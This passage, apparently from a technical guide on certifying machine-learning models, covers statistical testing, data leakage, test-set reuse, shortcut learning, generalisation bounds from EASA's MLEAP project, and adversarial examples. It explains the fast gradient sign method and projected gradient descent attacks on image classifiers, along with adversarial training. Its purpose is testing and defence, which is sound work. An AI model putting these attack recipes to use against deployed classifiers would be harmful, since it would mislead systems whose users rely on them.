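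These margins apply to the average over all castings, but the factory cares most about cracked ones. If one casting in twenty-five is cracked, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 400 cracked castings, and the Hoeffding margin for that group is 6.8 points. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on the certification scheme of the inspection company TÜV Austria, gives a similar example. A model looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. It could score 80% on a random sample by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the testers choose equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the model gets at least 60% of the red parts right. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers chose the sample, so the scheme requires a description precise enough for an outsider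 to repeat the selection.

Clause 9.3.4 of ISO/IEC's TR 5469 likewise warns that a single metric can obscure safety issues, and recommends counting safety-related misclassifications separately.

Showing that failures are rare takes a much larger test set. By the previous section's rule of roughly 3/p error-free inputs, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 photographs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Even a good model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 photographs by bad luck.

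All of this assumes independent samples. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same thing, so 10,000 frames from 100 clips are not independent. If the model got either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the Hoeffding margin would be almost 14 points.

### Cross-validation and separate testers

When labelled data are scarce, developers may be unwilling to leave thousands of examples out of training, so they can use cross-validation instead. In the common k-fold version, they split the data into k equal parts and train k models, leaving a different part out each time. With 5,000 photographs and k = 5, they train each model on 4,000 photographs and test it on the other 1,000, so every photograph is tested once. They then average the five error rates to estimate the error rate on new photographs.

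The cross-validation estimate describes the training procedure more than any one model. The factory will install a sixth model, trained on all 5,000 photographs, which nobody has tested on new data. The five scores also depend on one another because any two of the models share three-quarters of their training photographs. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves the result stated in its title, so the spread among the five scores is an unreliable guide to the uncertainty of their average. If the developers also use cross-validation to choose settings, they need to test the model on further data that played no part in the choice.

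The MLEAP researchers used a related procedure to check the stability of training. According to EASA's slides, they removed more and more of the training data for a model that detects dents in aircraft, retraining it each time. For one class of dent, accuracy stayed stable until they had removed 75% of the data. For another, it stayed at about 0.1, jumped once they had removed more than 55%, and then fell. Accuracy that improves when most of the data is removed suggests a problem with the data or the measurement, which a single test score would not have revealed.

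Aviation guidance separates choosing a model from testing it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes a cycle of training and validation in which developers compare architectures and settings and choose a single model. They use the test set only after making that choice. A footnote corrects a misleading phrase in the project's first report and warns that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on the same test set, because it may invalidate the guarantees. A later step, independent of the first two, checks that the developers used the data correctly throughout.

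### Leakage from the test into the training

Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use helps a model score well on the test. The clearest example is a photograph that appears in both the training set and the test set. A simulation in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, shows a less obvious one. It used 50 cases in two equal classes, each case with 5,000 measurements that were pure noise, so no model could have an expected error rate below 50% on new cases. They picked the 100 measurements that correlated best with the class across all 50 cases, then ran cross-validation. The average error rate was only 3%, because they had already used the held-out cases to choose the measurements.

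Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers altogether. They sorted the errors into eight types under three headings:

- **No clean separation of training and test data.** Researchers have no test set at all, fill in missing values or select measurements using both sets together, or leave duplicates in the two sets.
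- **Inputs the model should not have.** For example, a model predicts high blood pressure from a list of medicines that includes drugs for high blood pressure.
- **Test data that do not match the claim.** Researchers test a forecast on events from before the training period, put related cases in both sets, or leave difficult cases out of the test.

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined studies that predict civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They found leakage in all four, and once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better. The survey doesn't show how common leakage is in machine learning overall, because it covers fields where somebody had already found it.

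Commercial products have the same problem. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from audits. Some developers normalised features or removed outliers before splitting the data, or put images from the same video in both the training and test sets. Others collected data from different internet sources for different parts of the task, which may also cause leakage. The equivalent in the factory would be to use two photographs of a casting for training and a third for the test. The model could recognise the casting by a scratch and repeat its label from training. To prevent this, the developers should split the data by casting, or better, by production batch, before they do anything else.

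More test data will not expose leakage. If the factory splits 100,000 photographs as badly as it split 10,000, it gets a more precise estimate of accuracy on leaked data, not of accuracy on new photographs. To detect leakage, a reviewer has to trace how the data reached each set or collect a fresh sample after the developers have finished.

### Repeated use of one test set

The margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models no longer holds when developers use earlier scores to design later models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) described an extreme case that involves no learning. Someone submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers to a test with 10,000 questions and receives the exact score of each list. About half score slightly above 50%. The person reverses every answer on the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each question. The vote's expected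 score is about 60% because the earlier scores revealed information about the answer key, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Reusable Holdout* that a plausible analysis can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. They generated random data with 10,000 attributes and labels unrelated to any of them, using 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 for the held-out set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a threshold, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored about 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data.

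Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. In the same experiment, this program correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%. Testers can get part of the benefit more simply by giving developers a pass or a fail instead of an exact score.

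Researchers had tuned their models on the same public test sets for years, so much of the reported progress might have been illusory. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new sets. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

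The drops are large, but they do not have the pattern that test-set reuse would produce. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If researchers had merely adapted to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy and much of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) supported this explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. To match the difficulty of the old and new ImageNet pictures, Recht and colleagues had asked several people whether each picture showed the object in its label. With so few answers per picture, random error made some hard pictures look easy. After correcting for this error, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the average drop at 3.6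 points instead of 11.7.

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a broader check. Competitors can submit entries many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, while a second part, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that competitors' models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agree on far more pictures than their accuracy alone would explain, so testing 1,000 similar models gives far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to overfit the test set.

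Reuse therefore seems to have done less harm than leakage, at least on large test sets used in ordinary ways. A company with a few hundred test cases and a program that automatically tries thousands of settings can't assume the same. Language models have the further problem of benchmark contamination, where the test questions appear in the training text.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can do well on a clean, unused test set because the test set has the same quirks as the training data. Suppose the factory photographed most of its cracked castings on an inspection bench and most of its sound ones on the conveyor. A model could reach high accuracy by recognising the bench. A random split puts bench photographs in both sets, so this shortcut works equally well on both, and the generalisation gap is close to zero.

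*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes rules by where they work. A rule based on overfitting works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change. The intended rule works in all three cases. In the paper's demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the results showed that it had learned to classify them by position.

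*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on images from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on held-out images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. About 34% of the images from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other, and a network could identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly. On the combined data, ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

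To detect shortcuts, testers need data in which the suspected shortcut and the correct answer disagree, such as pictures of cracked castings on the conveyor and sound ones on the bench. They must therefore already suspect that the model relies on the bench. Methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influence a model's answer can suggest possible shortcuts, but Schweighofer and colleagues report that developers become overconfident when such a method highlights the middle of the object. They also found that some developers had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions.

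D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that whether a model learns a shortcut or the intended rule can depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The paper illustrates this with a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. If the data show growth of 0.1 per day, infection and recovery rates of 0.2 and 0.1 fit the early data just as well as rates of 0.6 and 0.5. In the standard equations, however, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of rates and about 1.5% with the second.

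The researchers then trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test set, with average accuracy of about 76% and a standard deviation of around 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than 2 points. They found similar divergence in medical models, for instance when eye-disease classifiers were tested on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

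A stress test, meaning a test under deliberately changed conditions, supports claims about the particular model tested. If the factory retrains its crack detector with the same code and photographs, the new version may match the old one on the held-out test but behave differently in evening light. The factory therefore has to repeat the stress tests after retraining.

### What generalisation bounds can certify

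EASA's objective LM-04 calls for generalisation bounds, which developers can calculate from the training data and the model, without a held-out set. The MLEAP project tested whether existing methods give useful bounds. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project between 2022 and 2024.

A simple bound shows the difficulty. Suppose developers agree, before they see any data, on a format in which b bits describe a model. There are at most 2ᵇ such models, and a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model training selects:

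error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

For a network with 8,321,914 parameters of 32 bits each and 60,000 training pictures, the square root, which gives the margin, is about 39 at 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information about the error rate. To reduce the margin to 0.10 with the same pictures, the developers would have to describe the network in about 1,700 bits, enough for 54 parameters. The margin is also about 0.10 with 13,000 parameters and 13 million independent examples, which suggests why small networks with large amounts of data do better.

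The network with 8,321,914 parameters comes from EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final MLEAP report. It was one of six that the consortium trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each trained network, the researchers calculated nine published bounds on the loss, many of them more refined than the one above. The bounds ranged from 1.2 to 147, while the measured gap was at most 0.4, so they were easy to meet. The report concludes that such a network would satisfy objective LM-14, the check against test data, but that this would give no confidence that performance on new data will be similar.

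The consortium then redesigned the network to improve its bounds, cutting it to 424,810 parameters:

| | Original network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8,321,914 | 424,810 |
| Lowest bound on the gap after training | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Loss on training data | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Loss on test data | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy on test data | 91% | 89% |

Some bounds fell below 1, but the network became worse at its task, and the guarantee was still too weak to have much practical value. In the report's example, a bound of 0.8 and a training loss of about 0.2 together limit the loss on new data to 1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 37% on average. A manufacturer that chose such a network for its guarantee would give up two points of measured accuracy.

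On the aviation tasks, the result depended on model size. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks. The bounds were inconclusive for deep networks, and they were vacuous before training began for the speech-recognition models that transcribe air traffic control. The project recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including statistical tests, simulation and an analysis of the remaining errors.

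*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that long-established generalization bounds can explain double descent and networks that fit random labels, provided that the bounds depend on how simply the trained model can be described instead of how many parameters it has. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) applies this approach to language models and derives bounds that become tighter as models grow, if the training text grows in proportion. These bounds apply to the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, so they don't certify that a model's answers are correct.

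A held-out test usually gives a buyer a better guarantee than a bound calculated from training data. A test on 10,000 independent photographs estimates the error rate to within 1.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. The bounds are mainly useful when there isn't enough data to set aside for a test, or for comparing designs before training.

Both methods assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. When the MLEAP researchers enlarged the clothing data with slightly rotated and shifted copies of the pictures, the loss on the unchanged test set fell until the training set had about 100,000 pictures and then rose. EASA's report attributes the rise to a training set that no longer represented the test set.

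Airbus's speech-recognition model similarly performed excellently on Airbus recordings from a few French airports but poorly on public recordings from elsewhere in Europe. EASA's slides describe this as "possible overfitting" and list the small number of airports, the audio quality and the type of model as potential causes. If the French test recordings were held out from training, distribution shift is a more likely explanation than overfitting, and a larger test at the same airports would not have revealed the problem.

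## Why can a tiny change to an input alter a model's answer?

Even a model that passes a properly run held-out test can give wrong answers for slightly altered inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such inputs very close to every picture they tried, and named them adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. The cause matters to testers because, if adversarial vulnerability were just a kind of overfitting, a small generalisation gap would be evidence against both failures, and one test would be enough.

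### The discovery

Engineers had generally assumed that a small enough change to a picture would not alter a good model's answer. Szegedy and colleagues checked this by searching for the smallest change that does. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r; θ) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a large network, so they minimised a weighted sum of ‖r‖ and the loss for the label l, and adjusted the weighting to find a small change that still produced l.

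The search succeeded for every picture on every network in the study. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The typical pixel had changed by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than 2 of 255 brightness levels.

Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full brightness range. People could hardly read the digits, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

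The researchers expected accidents of training to determine which changes fooled each network, so that different networks would be fooled by different changes. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for one network caused the other to misclassify 5.9% of pictures, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. Because of this effect, called transfer, attackers can develop adversarial examples on a model similar to their target.

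Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one training set. They suggested that the examples might be like the rational numbers among the real numbers, extremely rare but close to every point. That would explain why held-out tests miss them, but not why two networks trained on different pictures misclassify the same examples.

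### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Even the plainest kind of model, a weighted sum, has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Such a model computes a score

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and answers "cracked" if s is positive. An attacker may change each input xⱼ by some ηⱼ no larger than ε, which changes the score by w·η. The change is largest when every ηⱼ is ε times the sign of wⱼ, because each term then adds ε·|wⱼ| and none cancels another. If the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by ε·m·n.

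Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it has n = 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01, and let every input change by one brightness level, so that ε = 1/255. The effect depends on the signs of the changes:

- If the signs match those of the weights, the score moves by ε·m·n = (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9.
- If the signs are random, each term is +εm or −εm with equal probability. The terms mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by ε·m·√n, or about 0.015.

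The ratio between the two is √n, here about 388. Suppose the model converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A casting with a score of 3 then gets a 95% probability of being cracked. The matched change lowers the score to −2.9 and the probability to 5%, although no input changes by more than one brightness level. A typical random change moves the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

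Tests with random noise therefore miss the problem. The chance that random signs move the score by even a tenth of the matched amount is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so no feasible number of random trials would find a harmful pattern. The same arithmetic explains the remark in ISO/IEC TR 5469 that models vulnerable to adversarial attack are generally robust against noise.

Developers usually keep weights smaller when there are more inputs, but this does not change the ratio between the matched shift and the random shift. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the random shift stays constant as n grows, while the matched shift still grows with √n.

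Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Near a given picture, the loss is then roughly

ℓ(x + η) ≈ ℓ(x) + η·∇ₓℓ

where the gradient ∇ₓℓ lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. The gradient takes the place of the weights, so the most harmful change is

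η = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

This is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes a single gradient with the same procedure that developers use in training, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An MNIST picture has only 784 pixels, so fewer small effects add up and the attack needs a larger ε, though people can still read the digits.

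The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's gradient partly lines up with another's. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial examples fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions, and that larger regions are more likely to overlap between models. Neither finding fits the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points scattered like rational numbers.

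The assumption of linearity has held up less well. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding exactly where a straight path through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. If the linear account were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they did not, and that the path in the fast gradient sign direction crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes exact linearity, and the paper regards it as a refutation of the linear account. But the argument that small changes add up only requires the function to rise steadily in one direction, which a function made of many short pieces can still do.

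### Stronger attacks, and training against them

If the loss curves within the permitted range, a single step based on the gradient at the starting point may miss the worst change. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ) ), with the gradient taken at x⁽ᵗ⁾

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any input outside the perturbation set to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 and may change by up to 8 levels, in steps of 2. The attack starts at a random permitted value, say 125. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

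The method could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended at many different places, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be points with much higher loss that such attacks seldom find.

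Their main contribution was to put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training lowers T(θ), the average loss on the training sample. Adversarial training lowers the average worst-case loss on that sample:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max ℓ( f(x′; θ), yᵢ ) over all x′ in P(xᵢ)

In the notation of the first section, R is to W as T is to G. For each batch of photographs, the developers run projected gradient descent to find a harmful version of each photograph, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. They repeat this with the next batch, so the attack always targets the latest parameters.

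Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory, shows that the second step works for smooth functions, even though changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. If x′ is the worst permitted input, the gradient of the loss at x′ gives a direction in which R falls. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, but R still fell steadily in the experiments.

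| | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training, under the strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Before adversarial training, even the one-step attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 6.4%. The last row gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks later defeated many other defences that had scored well on this kind of measure.

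When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with large changes, the networks in effect overfitted to the attack. They fitted the narrow set of examples it produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every picture the same label, much like the function in the first section that calls every casting "sound". A boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each picture on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the pictures, so the network needs more capacity to learn it.

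Random noise has little effect on a model in testing, and training on it gives little protection against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, its error rate on one-step adversarial examples was 86.2%, only slightly below the original network's 89.4%. Training on adversarial examples lowered the rate to 17.9%.

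### Wrong labels that teach the right answer

The linear account explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why models learn weights that make this possible. One answer is that the weights fit chance patterns in the training sample. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the weights often respond instead to real patterns that people cannot see.

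They define a feature as any number computed from the input, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature g is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

A feature is robustly useful if it remains useful after an attacker has replaced each input x with the worst permitted x′. A useful but non-robust feature is useful on the original inputs but not after this attack.

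Suppose cracked castings reflect slightly less light, so that one region of the photograph is on average 2 brightness levels darker, with random variation of half a level. A rule based only on this difference would correctly classify about 98% of new castings. It would do equally well on training and test data, so it would not be overfitted. But an attacker allowed to brighten each pixel by 2 levels could make a typical cracked casting as bright as a typical sound one, and the rule would classify it as sound.

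To find out whether adversarial changes really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They altered the picture slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
4. They stored the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
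5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

If the alterations had exploited only accidental quirks of the first classifier, the new one would have learned nothing of use for ordinary pictures. It learned a good deal:

| Training data for the new classifier | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on an ordinary subset of ImageNet |
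|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most informative because every dog was relabeled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero.

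In a companion experiment, the researchers made training pictures that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with substantial robustness. When they repeated the procedure with the features used by an ordinary model, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore contribute to the vulnerability, along with the network design and training method.

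The same idea may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data would pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of visible, robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from this leakage. With fixed target classes, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

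Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations are not necessary. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. He thinks the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, which is known as distillation. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that this agrees with their account, because a first network that had learned only useless features would have nothing useful to pass on.

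In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made a different kind of adversarial example by searching for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still answer correctly. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the classifier trained on them labelled 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. His examples are bugs, meaning faults of one network that reflect nothing in the data.

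In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that adversarial examples can also come from bugs, including overfitting. They maintained only that a model without bugs would still be vulnerable as long as it relies on useful, non-robust features. Nakkiran's result supports this indirectly, because a new network learned nothing about ordinary pictures from the examples that did not transfer.

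### Where overfitting does play a part

A model can be vulnerable to adversarial changes without overfitting. One of the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST had an error rate of 10% on its training images and 9.4% on new ones, so it had no generalisation gap. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.1 still reduced its accuracy to zero.

Yet overfitting can also cause vulnerability directly. Nakkiran showed this with pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, 10% of them with the wrong label. A simple rule can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a large network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to flip its answer for almost every test picture.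 To fit a wrong label, the network has to change its answer sharply around that one picture, and this left it unstable almost everywhere. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Too little data can have a similar effect even when ordinary accuracy is high. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each input has d measurements, and measurement j is +θⱼ for one class and −θⱼ for the other, plus random noise. Each θⱼ is around 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation σ equal to a constant times d^(1/4). The developer does not know the θⱼ and estimates them by averaging n labelled examples, with the signs reversed for the second class. The model uses these estimates as its weights, and each is off by about σ/√n.

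For an ordinary new input, these errors are unrelated to the input's noise, so they largely cancel, and a single training example is enough for an error rate of 1% or less. An attacker can make the errors add up by matching the signs of the weights. When the errors are large compared with the θⱼ, the attack moves the score by roughly ε·d·σ/√n, while the score that separates the classes is about d. The attack fails only if ε·σ/√n is below about 1, which requires n to be larger than about ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the required number of examples is proportional to ε²√d. Quadrupling the number of measurements per input therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, although one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

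A better training method would do little to make up for a shortage of examples. Schmidt and colleagues showed that with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. This result depends on the kind of data. If each measurement can only be +1 or −1, rounding the altered inputs back to those values removes the need for extra examples. MNIST pictures are almost purely black and white, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

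The same researchers measured the gap in practice on CIFAR-10. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of new ones, a gap W − R of about 50 points. Its accuracy on unaltered new pictures was about 87%, so a model can overfit in its robustness when its ordinary accuracy gives little sign of it.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that this gap widens as training goes on. In ordinary training, the error on new data usually keeps falling or levels off. In adversarial training, robust error on new pictures reached its lowest point soon after the developers first reduced the size of the training steps. It then rose while robust loss on the training pictures kept falling, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

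| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Larger networks did not prevent this overfitting. The usual remedies, such as penalties on large parameters or extra training pictures made by cutting and blending existing ones, did no better than stopping training early. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from choosing a good moment to stop. With early stopping, the basic method of Mądry and colleagues reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer and more elaborate method. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES train to the end, its robust error was 50.6%.

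The lowest errors in the table somewhat understate the error on new data, because the researchers chose the best point in training by looking at the test set. To avoid this mistake, which the previous section warned against, developers should use separate data to decide when to stop training.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. Some theory suggests that such a loss is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues found that robust training can prevent a model from learning the most accurate classifier. They note that Tsipras and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion, also using a theoretical model with robust and non-robust features.

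Suppose the photographs in the invented brightness example also contain a robust feature, a visible dark line, that gives the right answer for 95% of castings, and that the two features make their mistakes independently. A model that combines them would be right about 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift brightness by 2 levels can give every casting the brightness typical of the other class. No model can then guarantee more than 95% accuracy, and one that reaches 95% under attack has to ignore brightness, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 4 points.

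This proves only that a conflict can occur. Ilyas and colleagues describe a closely related case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. Ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust. In general, if inputs from different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, no altered input can be within ε of two classes. A rule that labels each input by its nearest class then makes no mistakes, with or without an attacker. The castings example does not meet this condition, because some castings from different classes look alike in both features.

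The effect of adversarial training on accuracy also varies between experiments. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a large, slightly overfitted network against the milder one-step attack, which cut its MNIST error rate from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. In that case adversarial training reduced ordinary overfitting. The large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 could come from a real conflict between features, but too little data or too small a network would also produce such a loss. A company should measure the loss on its own task and should not accept a trade-off as an excuse for poor robustness.

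### Which explanations still stand

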